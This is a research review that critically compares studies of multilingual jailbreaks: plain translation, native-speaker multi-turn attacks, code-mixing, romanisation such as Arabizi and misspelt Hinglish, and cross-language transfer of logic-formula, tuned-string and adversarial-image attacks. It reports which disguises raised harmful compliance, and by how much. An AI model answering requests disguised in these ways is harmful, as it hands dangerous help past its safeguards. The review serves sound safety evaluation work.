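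Plain translation mostly failed to get harmful requests past the models' refusals. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili, or about eight and six prompts. Language had no statistically significant effect on the share of harmful answers (p = 0.089), although it did affect how often the models gave irrelevant ones. With so few prompts, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and all seven models had their lowest rate of harmful answers in English.

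Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% in Swahili from the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, and conclude that developers have since improved their safeguards. The contrast is misleading because the 83.49% must come from the condition with an added jailbreak. When ChatGPT received plain requests in all the MultiJail languages, only 44.76% of the prompts drew an unsafe answer in at least one language, so the rate for Swahili alone cannot be higher than that. Safeguards may still have improved, since GPT-4's 53% in Zulu is much higher than any rate in the newer test, but that comparison also involves different prompts and developers.

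A small test of an open model also found low rates of unsafe answers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests in English and on machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A guard model, a classifier that screens text for harmful content, flagged no answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 of 375 in total (9.3%). The gap between English and the other languages is unlikely to be chance, but the differences among those five are too small to support any conclusions. The test also can't show whether the higher counts came from weak safety training, translation errors or mistakes by the guard model.

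Published rates can differ widely even for one model in one language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the same Llama model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, while the smaller test found at most eight unsafe answers in 75. The two studies used different requests and graders, and the 2025 paper counted compliance while the smaller test counted unsafe answers.

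Newer models can still have sizeable gaps, such as the 13.7 points that Neuwinger and colleagues measured for Olmo-3.1-32B. Plain translation therefore still gets some requests through, but the 2023 rates are a poor guide to how many.

### Longer conversations and native speakers

Many jailbreaks now spread a request over several messages, each of which looks fairly harmless alone. Marx and Dunaiski tested whether this works in African languages. They machine-translated a collection of 537 English conversations in which people had gotten past a model's refusals, then kept the 55 with the best translations. A program sent the messages one by one to all seven models.

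In a further experiment, native speakers corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. They could send up to ten messages and consult the first five from the original conversation.

| Language | Automated, seven models | Native speakers, three models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 |
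| Swahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 |
| Zulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 |
| Xhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 |

The study reports that native speakers raised the average success rate from 59.8% to 75.8%, and it calls translation quality the critical factor in low-resource languages. Some evidence supports this. In the automated conversations, translation quality correlated strongly with success (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the measure), and the models gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in Xhosa and Zulu. But Afrikaans, which had the best translations, is also closely related to Dutch and fairly close to English, so the models may just work better in it, even though it makes up the same share of Common Crawl as Swahili (0.0095%).

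The English results are the main problem for the paper's explanation. They rose by 15.3 points, more than the Zulu or Xhosa results, even though English requests needed no translation. People can try something else after a refusal, while the program kept following its script, and this difference alone could account for most of the improvement.

The automated average of 59.8% and the native speakers' average of 75.8% aren't comparable either. The automated test covered seven models, while the native speakers tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in the automated test. The 59.8% is a simple average of the five languages, but the 75.8% presumably gives more weight to languages with more conversations, since a simple average would be 72.1%. Both figures also include English. For the four African languages alone, the simple average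 rises from 56.6% in the automated test to 68.1% in the native speakers' test.

Results depended heavily on the individual speaker. Each language had three speakers except Swahili, which had one. In Zulu, the speakers' success rates ranged from 29.17% to 78.79%, a wider spread than the range between languages. The speakers also decided for themselves whether a conversation had turned harmful, so some of the variation may come from different standards. Because only one person tested Swahili, its tiny improvement is weak evidence about the language.

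Translating a long conversation did not by itself make this kind of attack more successful in the automated test. The average success rate was higher in English than in any of the other languages. The comparison favours English somewhat, because the collection contained only conversations that had already worked in English. But some models are more vulnerable in English even without such a selection, as *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found for Grok.

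### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, evaluated ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, the study counted only the requests that the model had answered safely in English, which excludes requests an attacker would have no reason to translate. The models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

These rates are much higher than those of Marx and Dunaiski, but part of a bypass rate can arise even if language has no effect. Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to a separate random fifth of harmful requests in each language, including English. Then 20% of the requests it answered safely in English would get an unsafe answer in Zulu, even though the language made no difference. The bypass rate also excludes requests that got an unsafe answer in English and a safe one in Zulu. To work out how much translation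 contributes, we would need to know how often the same model changes its answer when someone repeats or rewords the request in English.

The rule also makes the models hard to rank. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same answers using three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. An invented example shows how a ranking can flip even when the answers stay the same. Two models each refuse 100 requests in English, but the requests are of different kinds.

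| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: refused in English | 80 | 50 |
| Hate speech: answered in translation | 20 (25%) | 15 (30%) |
| Fraud: refused in English | 20 | 50 |
| Fraud: answered in translation | 10 (50%) | 20 (40%) |
| Rate over all requests | 30% | 35% |
| Average of the two kinds | 37.5% | 35% |

Model A looks safer if we pool the requests, but model B looks safer if we give both kinds equal weight. Neither method is wrong, and a company choosing a model from such a ranking could easily pick a different one depending on how the researchers averaged the results.

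The study found that the risk is concentrated in certain language families, and that the order of the families by risk is broadly similar across the ten models. However, it could not separate this order from the effect of broken translations. If translation software garbles requests more often in one family than in another, a model may fail to recognise them as harmful, or a grader may misjudge the odd answers. The family would then look riskier for reasons that have little to do with safety training. The study also found that the models differ in which families they are weak in, and this narrower finding held under all its controls.

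Welo Data, a company that evaluates AI models for developers and other businesses, presents what appears to be the same study. Its page for *Global Security Blind Spots* offers a research paper whose title begins the same way and which covers the same number of languages. Welo Data (2026) names Dr Fernando Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation, so the study's author almost certainly works there. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the multilingual testing that its publications recommend. Welo Data (2025) announced its findings in a press release on 25 November 2025, so if the paper uses the same data, the ten models are at least that old.

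Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) took its prompts from existing collections, including AdvBench and MultiJail. Commercial software translated them, and people checked samples of the translations. An automatic grader judged more than 210,000 answers, which works out to about 266 prompts per model and language. Some prompts were merely controversial or safe, so the unsafe rates may not be comparable with those from tests that use only harmful requests.

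The post also reports that overall unsafe rates rose from English to the low-resource languages by 20 to 25 percentage points for the most affected models and by less than 6 for the least affected. The models with the smallest rise were unsafe in every language, including English, so a small rise does not mean that a model is safe.

The post's account of language families is less careful than the paper's. It reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages (the latter include Zulu, Swahili and Yoruba) than in low-resource Indo-European ones, and it attributes this to differences in the available data. It does not mention that broken translations could produce the same pattern. The rate of unsafe answers also differs by less than the odds do. If the rate in the Indo-European languages were 25%, odds 60% to 90% higher would mean a rate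 of roughly 35% to 39%.

### Are the answers any use?

A translated request helps an attacker only if the model interprets it correctly and gives an accurate, coherent answer in a language it may handle badly. The answer must also still be usable after translation back into English. Yong and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's translated answers were coherent, on topic and harmful. But the answers that AIM elicited in English were more detailed and used more technical vocabulary, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4's better command of English.

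Other models did much worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested eight attacks with 50 requests on each of three models and scored the same answers in several ways. Translation into low-resource languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a keyword method, which checks for typical refusal phrases. The count fell to 94 (62.7%) with a classifier trained to recognise successful attacks, and to four (2.7%) with a stricter scorer. Translation ranked first among the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the strictest.

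Of the 50 final answers from Vicuna, an open model from 2023, 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated the prompt as a translation task. These answers contain no refusal, but they give attackers nothing beyond their own request. The 2.7% figure does not refute the results for GPT-4, however, because the people who labelled GPT-4's answers classed mere translations as "unclear".

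How well the model knows the language also matters. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers for harm, comprehension and helpfulness. When models did not engage with Yoruba prompts, it was mainly because they did not understand them, so much of their apparent safety was incompetence. That protection will not last if developers improve a model's Yoruba without also teaching it to refuse in Yoruba. In Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English, cultural stereotypes were the harm most likely to get past the models' refusals. Such stereotypes can hurt people even when they give an attacker no technical help.

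Plain translation therefore shows that safety training does not cover every language a model can respond in, and that finding the gap takes almost no skill. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker gets something valuable. In 2023, a single English role-play prompt worked about as well against GPT-4 as translation into Zulu and gave better answers. Instructions that are on topic may also be wrong, or no more useful than the results of a web search. To measure the gain, researchers would have to compare the best answer an attacker can get through translation with the best one available in English, and have an expert in the subject judge whether either would work.

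## What happens when a harmful request mixes languages or changes script?

An attacker can mix languages within a request or write it in another script, as many people do in everyday messages, rather than translate the whole request.

### Ordinary writing that looks like an attack

Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, is the default way of typing for hundreds of millions of people, according to *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026). Lemofouet and colleagues likewise describe code-switching as a norm of communication in African settings. In *Going PLACES* (2026), testers in the Global South tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures and could write in any language. One tester's prompt was in English except for the Hausa word for animals, asking for a picture of some *dabbobi*.

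Many Arabic speakers text in Arabizi, which spells Arabic in Latin letters by sound and uses digits for sounds that English lacks, such as 7 for ح and 3 for ع. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* that young people use it most, sometimes because they have little practice writing Arabic script or their keyboard lacks it. A more formal romanisation, used mainly by learners and linguists, marks these sounds with accented letters (ḥ for ح).

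Making a model reject any text that looks unusual would shut out all these people. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested a filter that measures a text's perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts it. Harmful requests had a perplexity of 23.4 in ordinary English and 419.8 in misspelt Hinglish. But harmless requests in misspelt Hinglish had a perplexity of 440.2, so a filter strict enough to stop the harmful ones would stop the harmless ones about as often.

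### Four kinds of change

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, a paper for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, compared four ways of changing the same request. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless twin for each, with the same structure and length. They then produced four versions of every request in each of 18 languages:

- a plain machine translation;
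- a round-trip translation, from English into the language, back into English and into the language again;
- a transliteration, which puts the translated request into another script (Latin letters for most languages, Cyrillic for French and Spanish);
- a code-switched version, which translates only the words that differ from the harmless twin and leaves the rest in English.

The three models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. All three came out in the second half of 2024 and are small compared with commercial chatbots. The table shows how some of the success rates changed when the researchers did more than translate the request.

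| Model | Language | Plain translation | Further change | Rate with that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Hindi | 15% | Round-trip translation | 48% |
| Llama | Hindi | 15% | Romanisation | 99% |
| Aya | Korean | 14% | Round-trip translation | 51% |
| Aya | Korean | 14% | Romanisation | 98% |
| Llama | Yoruba | 100% | Mixing with English | 82% |
| Llama | Zulu | 97% | Mixing with English | 85% |
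| Qwen | Yoruba | 75% | Romanisation | 0% |
| Qwen | Scottish Gaelic | 90% | Romanisation | 0% |

Romanisation had the largest effect. On Llama, it also succeeded 99% of the time in Korean and 97% in Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of training text. Plain translation into the best-resourced languages succeeded only about 8% of the time.

Mixing with English remained effective in the languages with the least data. Mixed requests succeeded 62% of the time on Aya in both Yoruba and Zulu, while those in Guarani succeeded 42% of the time on Aya and 46% on Llama. On Llama, translating the whole request into Yoruba or Zulu worked better than mixing, so mixing gave the attacker no advantage there. Mixing probably did help against Aya, where full translation into the lowest-resource languages succeeded only about 35% of the time.

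The paper suggests that round-trip translation works because it makes the phrasing more natural, but three passes through translation software seem unlikely to do that. It seems at least as likely that each pass removed some of the harmful meaning, leaving less reason to refuse the request.

### When a misunderstanding counts as a success

*Minionese* counts an attack as successful if WildGuard, a guard model, does not classify the answer as a refusal. This rule matters most for the code-switched requests. Suppose an English request asks for a letter to a group of people, and only the words describing the letter's purpose are in Yoruba. A model that can't read those words might guess and write a friendly letter, which the study would count as a successful attack.

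The researchers filtered out incoherent answers, but only by checking that each answer was in English or the target language, had valid characters and was at least 20 characters long. A friendly letter would pass this filter, as would an answer that only says, in English, that the message seems to be in Yoruba. WildGuard's labels matched human judgements on every answer in a random sample, which suggests that it identifies refusals well but doesn't show that the other answers were harmful.

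The harmless twins could help settle this. If a model writes much the same letter for a harmful request and its twin, it has probably missed the difference between them. The paper uses the twins mainly to study the models' internal activations.

The 0% for romanised Yoruba is harder to explain. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a language's script determines how vulnerable it is to transliteration. But Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanising it should do little more than remove the accents and the dots under some letters. Scottish Gaelic has only the accents on some vowels to remove, yet its rate on Qwen fell from 90% to 0%. Losing a few accents seems unlikely to make a model refuse all 385 requests when it had answered most of them before.

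The paper's appendix gives no cause, but it warns that machine translation errors may have distorted the results, particularly for transliteration. The conversion program may have damaged the text so badly that Qwen answered that it could not understand, and WildGuard may have classified those answers as refusals. Reading a few dozen of the romanised Yoruba prompts and their answers would probably resolve the question.

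Some of the paper's other figures contradict each other. For romanised text on Qwen, it reports rates 38 points below English for Yoruba and 44 points below for Scottish Gaelic. If both are at 0%, the English rate would have to be both 38% and 44%. Romanised Russian is 48 points below English, which would require an English rate of at least 48%. This result is also a counterexample to the paper's explanation, since Russian changes script when romanised but became less vulnerable than English.

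The paper reports that Aya complied in 95% of cases in the lowest-resource tier. That tier has five languages and four kinds of change, so 95% appears to mean 19 of 20 combinations, but Aya's rate was 0% for two of them (romanised Yoruba and romanised Scottish Gaelic). The very high rates for Korean, Chinese and Hindi may still be correct, since the rates for plain translation into Korean and Hindi were low by comparison. The exact numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

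### Romanised Arabic, labelled by hand

Al Ghanim and colleagues measured how often models misunderstand romanised text. They translated all 520 AdvBench requests into Arabic, proofread the translations and converted them into three romanised forms. They sent each version to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, from early 2024, and sorted the answers by hand.

| Model and form of the request | Refused | Only translated or converted | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
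|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 95.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with digits | 17.1% | 18.5% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without digits | 32.3% | 11.2% | 46.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, accented letters | 35.8% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabic script | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with digits | 44.8% | 1.4% | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without digits | 60.8% | 1.7% | 32.9% | 4.6% |
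| Claude 3 Sonnet, accented letters | 90.2% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

Applying the rule from *Minionese* to GPT-4's answers would give an attack success rate of 64% for accented letters and 83% for Arabizi with digits. Human labellers found only 12.1% and 3.5% of the answers unsafe. Romanisation still increased unsafe answers from 13 in Arabic script to 63 with accented letters, but in most cases where GPT-4 no longer refused, its answer was confused rather than unsafe.

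The romanised text may have been harder to read than what people type. The researchers replaced each Arabic letter with a fixed equivalent, so the result left out the short vowels that Arabic script usually omits. Their Arabizi for "sweet" is "7lw", but a person would more likely type "7elw" or "helw". With more natural spelling, both models would probably have misunderstood fewer requests, and might have refused or answered more of them.

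Claude 3 Sonnet also had trouble with harmless romanised requests. It wrote a blog post encouraging friendship and love when asked in English or in Arabic script, but when asked in romanised Arabic with accented letters, it replied that it could not reproduce copyrighted material. It gave the same irrelevant reason in at least 14% of its refusals of harmful requests in that form, so some of its apparent safety came from a fault that also affected ordinary users.

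GPT-4 became much safer when the researchers told it to convert the text to its original script and translate it into English before answering. Unsafe answers to requests with accented letters fell from 12.1% to 0.8%, and misunderstandings from 28.7% to 15.6%. This suggests that GPT-4 could recognise most of the requests as harmful once it had decoded them properly. The test used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the instruction also improves answers to ordinary questions.

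*TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak prompts in African languages, also counts answers that evade the request separately from refusals and harmful answers. Switching from English to an African language mainly increased the share of evasive answers and did not consistently increase the share of harmful ones. Evasion was more common in Amharic than its resource level would predict. The paper suggests that Amharic's Ge'ez script may be the cause, but Amharic is the only language in the set with a non-Latin script, so another feature of the language could be responsible.

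### Why a South Asian benchmark found the opposite

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, report that romanisation makes jailbreaks less successful. They tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The models ranged from older open models to GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4, released in mid-2025. The average success rate fell from 75.5% in the native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters, and to 48.8% when lines in the two scripts alternated. The rate fell in every language, by 23 points in Tamil and 43 in Urdu.

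These figures measure how often the model agreed to do harmless tasks, not how often it gave harmful answers. The prompts placed typical jailbreak instructions, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, around harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text. The model had to reply in a fixed JSON format and state whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. The study counted agreement to comply as a successful jailbreak.

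When the researchers removed the required format, nearly every model did nearly every task, and the "jailbreak success rate" rose to between 93% and 100%. This suggests that the models had not been refusing simply because they were suspicious of the jailbreak instructions. The format caused refusals even without those instructions. Llama 3.3 70B refused 92% of harmless tasks when it had to reply in JSON, and none when it could reply freely.

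The study also counted any reply with a broken format as an abstention, so a model that was confused by romanised text and gave a malformed reply would look safer. In *Minionese*, the same confusion could make a model look less safe. The two benchmarks could therefore show opposite effects of romanisation even if the models reacted to it in the same way.

The effect also varied greatly between models. Romanisation lowered the rate by 64 points for Gemma 2 9B, by 9 for GPT-4o and by almost nothing for Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages. Gemma's rate may have fallen more because it had more trouble reading romanised text, but the benchmark didn't measure comprehension separately. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give one example of a harmful request in Odia that several models answered in its native script and often refused in Latin letters, but the systematic comparison of scripts covered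 only the harmless tasks.

### Mixing ten languages, or two

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested requests that mixed about eight languages on average, with English making up a fifth of the tokens. They had GPT-4o write each one by combining all ten language versions of a request from MultiJail, a set of 315. They tested ten models in May and June 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

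Across the six models for which the paper gives full results, the average share of unsafe answers was 14.2% in English, 26.0% in Javanese and 30.4% with the mixture. Using Javanese alone, a low-resource language, therefore produced most of the increase over English. Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception, with 3.2% unsafe answers for the mixture and 13.4% in Korean. The researchers suspect that Anthropic had trained it on these requests, since many come from a dataset the company published.

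The paper's headline figure, 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, doesn't match these results, in which the rate more than doubled. The figure may be a mistake, since 46.74% is the success rate of the mixture on Qwen 1.5. The English rates also look too high. GPT-4o supposedly included a refusal in 99.2% of its English answers and unsafe content in 13.7%, so at least one answer in eight would have to contain both. If the grader flagged too many answers in every condition, the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates.

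Misunderstanding can explain only part of the effect. When the researchers used a model instead of humans to translate the English requests, GPT-4o gave a relevant response to 87.3% of the mixtures, up from 67.2%. Its rate of unsafe answers fell only slightly, from 26.0% to 23.5%, and stayed well above the English rate.

In a further experiment with GPT-4o and Llama 3, the attack success rate rose with the number of languages and with the share of low-resource ones. Mixing two languages was more effective than using one, which is the most relevant result for ordinary users. Lemofouet and colleagues cite another study of language mixing, by Song and colleagues, that found success rates of up to 67% on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4.

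Aswal and Jaiswal tested Hinglish, a mixture that people really use. They rewrote 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios in English, turned these into Hinglish, and then misspelt the sensitive words by sound, as people often do in text messages ("dezain" for "design"). They tested four models from 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The last column of the table shows the share of answers to misspelt Hinglish, excluding refusals, that were relevant to the request.

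| Model | English | Hinglish | Misspelt Hinglish | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama understood the misspelt requests almost perfectly and still answered many of them. This is the strongest evidence that changing the form of a request can weaken refusals without confusing the model. Gemma and Mistral understood the misspelt requests less well, and were no less safe with them than with ordinary Hinglish. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It reports that the words that signal harm influence a model less when the request mixes languages.

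Adding a known English jailbreak text to misspelt Hinglish requests lowered their success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 50% to between 0% and 18%, depending on the text. In the 2023 tests by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, a jailbreak text made translated requests far more effective. GPT-4o-mini had probably learned to recognise such texts, so requests that looked like ordinary messages worked better.

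Aswal and Jaiswal also repeated the ten-language attack on their own requests, and only 22% to 44% of the answers that weren't refusals were relevant. However, they had an interest in showing that this rival method was worse than theirs.

### How far the results agree

The three studies that counted unsafe answers found similar increases for OpenAI's models. Romanising Arabic with accented letters added about 10 percentage points on GPT-4, mixing ten languages added 12 on GPT-4o, and ordinary Hinglish added 14 on GPT-4o-mini. The agreement is partly luck, since the studies used different requests and graders, and the first measured its increase from Arabic instead of English. Still, these increases are far smaller than the jump from 15% to 99% that *Minionese* reports for Hindi. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in that benchmark, rose by 28 points with Hinglish and 57 with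 misspelt Hinglish, so small open models may really be more vulnerable.

All the language models in those three studies date from 2024 or earlier. But Aswal and Jaiswal found that misspelt Hinglish also worked on image generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro, which is based on the much newer Gemini 3 Pro.

None of these attack tests used messages that bilingual people had written of their own accord. *Minionese* inserted translated words into English sentences without adjusting the grammar, *IndicJR* used a transliteration program with standardised spelling, and only the Hinglish requests were written by people. Real messages would have less regular spelling than program output, which might make them even harder for a model to process. They would also be closer to the informal text in pretraining data, and a model that processes them more easily could give more harmful answers or more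 refusals.

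## Does an attack built in one language work in the others?

Researchers develop and test most attacks in English. An attacker who can reuse one in Swahili or Turkish doesn't have to build another, and a model whose developer has blocked the attack in English may still be vulnerable to it in other languages. How well an attack transfers between languages depends heavily on whether it reaches the model through the prompt, an image that accompanies the prompt, or the training data.

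### Two English jailbreaks in ten languages

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested two existing jailbreaks in four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese), three medium-resource ones (Turkish, Arabic and Korean) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). They used AdvBench and the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, which is more varied. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

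One attack rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic and presents the task as an exercise in interpreting formulas. To translate it, the researchers changed the words inside the formula and kept the logical structure. The other attack is a prompt template that combines rules discouraging refusals with a string of characters that a program has tuned to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The researchers used a version tuned for GPT-4o on all six models.

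The paper concludes that high-resource languages are safer than low-resource ones for plain requests but more vulnerable to attacks. As a check on this conclusion, the table gives the average rates of unsafe answers in the paper's HarmBench results for the four high-resource and the three low-resource languages.

| Model | Plain, high | Plain, low | Logic, high | Logic, low | Template, high | Template, low |
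|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 36% | 70% | 27% | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 30% | 54% | 39% | 97% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 50% | 65% | 38% | 93% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 40% | 60% | 43% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 6% | 56% | 60% | 21% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 3% | 8% | 15% | 23% | 26% |

The conclusion holds for the three smallest models. With the template, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 99.0% of the requests in English and 58.0% in Telugu. The conclusion fails for the two commercial models. Under the same template, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% in English to 47.5% in Swahili, and GPT-4o's rose from 15.0% in English to 82.0% in Bengali. Llama-3.1-70B's results fit the conclusion under the logic attack but contradict it under the template. The template produced much the same contrasts on AdvBench (99%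 and 67% for Qwen, 0.2% and 51% for Sonnet, 11% and 93% for GPT-4o), so they aren't specific to one set of requests. The paper's general statement comes from ranking the languages across all six models, half of which are small open models.

### Weak in the language, or hardened in English?

Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in languages they know well. A jailbreak is harder to interpret than a plain request because the model has to follow the trick as well as the request.

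This explanation has good support for the small models. An attack that confuses a model can reduce the number of harmful answers. In eight of the twelve combinations of four open models and three low-resource languages, the logic attack produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain request. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of the plain Telugu requests but only 19.0% of the Telugu formulas. In the high- and medium-resource languages, the attack raised the rate of unsafe answers on all four models.

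The scoring probably widens this gap. Every HarmBench rate in the paper is a multiple of half a percentage point, as expected if each is a share of 200 requests. Garbled answers therefore seem to have stayed in the total and counted as "not unsafe", like refusals. On AdvBench, however, the logic attack succeeded with 77.7% of the Telugu requests on Qwen2.5-7B, more than in English (63.5%) and four times the HarmBench figure. The model's ability in Telugu was the same in both tests, so one of the two numbers may be wrong.

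GPT-4o and Sonnet were safer in English, plausibly because their developers trained them to resist known attacks mostly with English examples. Poor comprehension can't explain the difference, because English is the language they understand best. In English, the template lowered Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers from 6.0% for plain requests to zero, as if the template itself were a warning sign. In one of the paper's examples, Sonnet refused an English request about disabling the tracker on a rental scooter and remarked on what the user was trying to get it to do, but it supplied the steps when asked in Turkish. GPT-4o also resisted the template in English far better than Qwen did, although the template had been tuned for GPT-4o. OpenAI may have trained later versions against it. Similarly, Aswal and Jaiswal found that well-known English jailbreak texts made their Hinglish requests less successful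 against GPT-4o-mini.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B hint more clearly that vulnerability depends on which languages Meta chose to support, not on how much text each language has. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, including English, Spanish and German but none of the other seven in this test. With the template, the 70B model gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of requests in English and 23.5% in both Spanish and German. In the seven unsupported languages, the rates ran from 77.0% in Chinese, which has an enormous amount of text, to 92.0% in Turkish. The 8-billion-parameter Llama supports the same languages but still gave unsafe answers at least 94% of the time in English, Spanish and German, so official support alone did not protect it.

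If hardening against known attacks explains the English advantage, a new attack should work about equally well in every language that a strong model understands. The logic attack comes close to testing this, because it dates from 2025 and was probably too recent for OpenAI to have trained GPT-4o against it. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 61.0% of the English formulas and to between 44.0% and 65.0% of those in the other languages, including 54.5% in Telugu. The rate in Bengali was 63.0%, close to the English rate, whereas the template had produced a large gap between the two languages.

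However, this explanation doesn't fit all the results. GPT-4o was even safer against the template in Turkish (5.0%) and Spanish (7.5%) than in English, and OpenAI is unlikely to have put more effort into hardening the model in Turkish than in English. Neither language skill nor resource level predicts Sonnet's rates, which were 8.0% in Arabic, 13.0% in Bengali, 44.0% in Turkish and 45.0% in Chinese.

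### How far to trust these rates

Native speakers checked a sample of 100 graded answers in nine of the ten languages, and their agreement was acceptable to good (0.70 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Nobody checked Swahili, the language in which Sonnet's rate was 47.5%. But speakers did check Turkish and Chinese, where the rates were similar, so a grading error is unlikely to explain the gap.

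For the logic attack, the differences between languages may be partly due to wording. When the researchers replaced the words in the formulas with synonyms, the rates of unsafe answers often changed a lot. Translating a formula also replaces all its words, so a five- or ten-point difference between two languages could come from the translator's word choices.

Results from the template don't reliably show how the six models compare, because strings that a program tunes on one model often don't work on another developer's model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tuned strings on the small Qwen3-4B to make AI agents obey instructions hidden in the material they process. The strings worked in 22% to 30% of cases on two versions of a much larger Qwen model, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who tuned the template for Sonnet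 might therefore succeed more often than Atil and colleagues did, including in English.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report that English jailbreak instructions carry over strongly to South Asian languages. The success rate, averaged over their models, was above 58% in every language and 70% in Hindi and Urdu. But their benchmark counts agreeing to do harmless tasks as a success, so this mostly shows that the models will work on Hindi material when the surrounding instructions are in English.

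### Images altered in one language

Some models accept an image along with text. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, which the language model processes together with the prompt. An attacker can change an image in much finer steps than text. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate how each pixel should change to make the right answer less likely, apply a tiny change, and repeat.

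Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested whether such changes work across languages. They attacked two open models, PALO and PARROT, whose developers added other languages late, by fine-tuning an existing image-and-text design on multilingual instructions. For an image *i*, a prompt *t* and a correct caption *y*, both in the same language, a program looked for the change δ that most increased the model's error *J* on the correct caption:

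δ* = arg max *J*( *f*(*i* + δ, *t*), *y* ), with no pixel value changing by more than 8 steps out of 255

Here *f* is the model. The limit of 8 steps keeps the change hard to see. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the researchers showed the altered image to the same model with a prompt in a different language. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the resulting caption with a correct one in that language. The attack had used only one language, so any damage to captions in another language had carried over from it.

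Attacks built in one language generally worked in others, for both short captions and longer descriptions, including attacks built in lower-resource languages such as Bengali and tested in English and French. The attacks' strength did vary with the language used to build them. When the researchers scored captions in English, images altered with English captions did the most damage. Images altered with Chinese and other well-covered languages also did a lot, and those altered with lower-resource languages did less. For longer descriptions, PALO was about equally vulnerable to attacks built in any of the languages, while English and Chinese attacks remained the strongest against PARROT.

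Malik and colleagues attribute the transfer to a representation that the languages share. A simpler explanation may be that the same vision encoder processes the picture whatever language the prompt is in. If the altered pixels corrupt the encoder's output, the model will describe the wrong thing in both Bengali and English. An attack on the encoder alone, with no caption in any language, would show how much the choice of language contributes.

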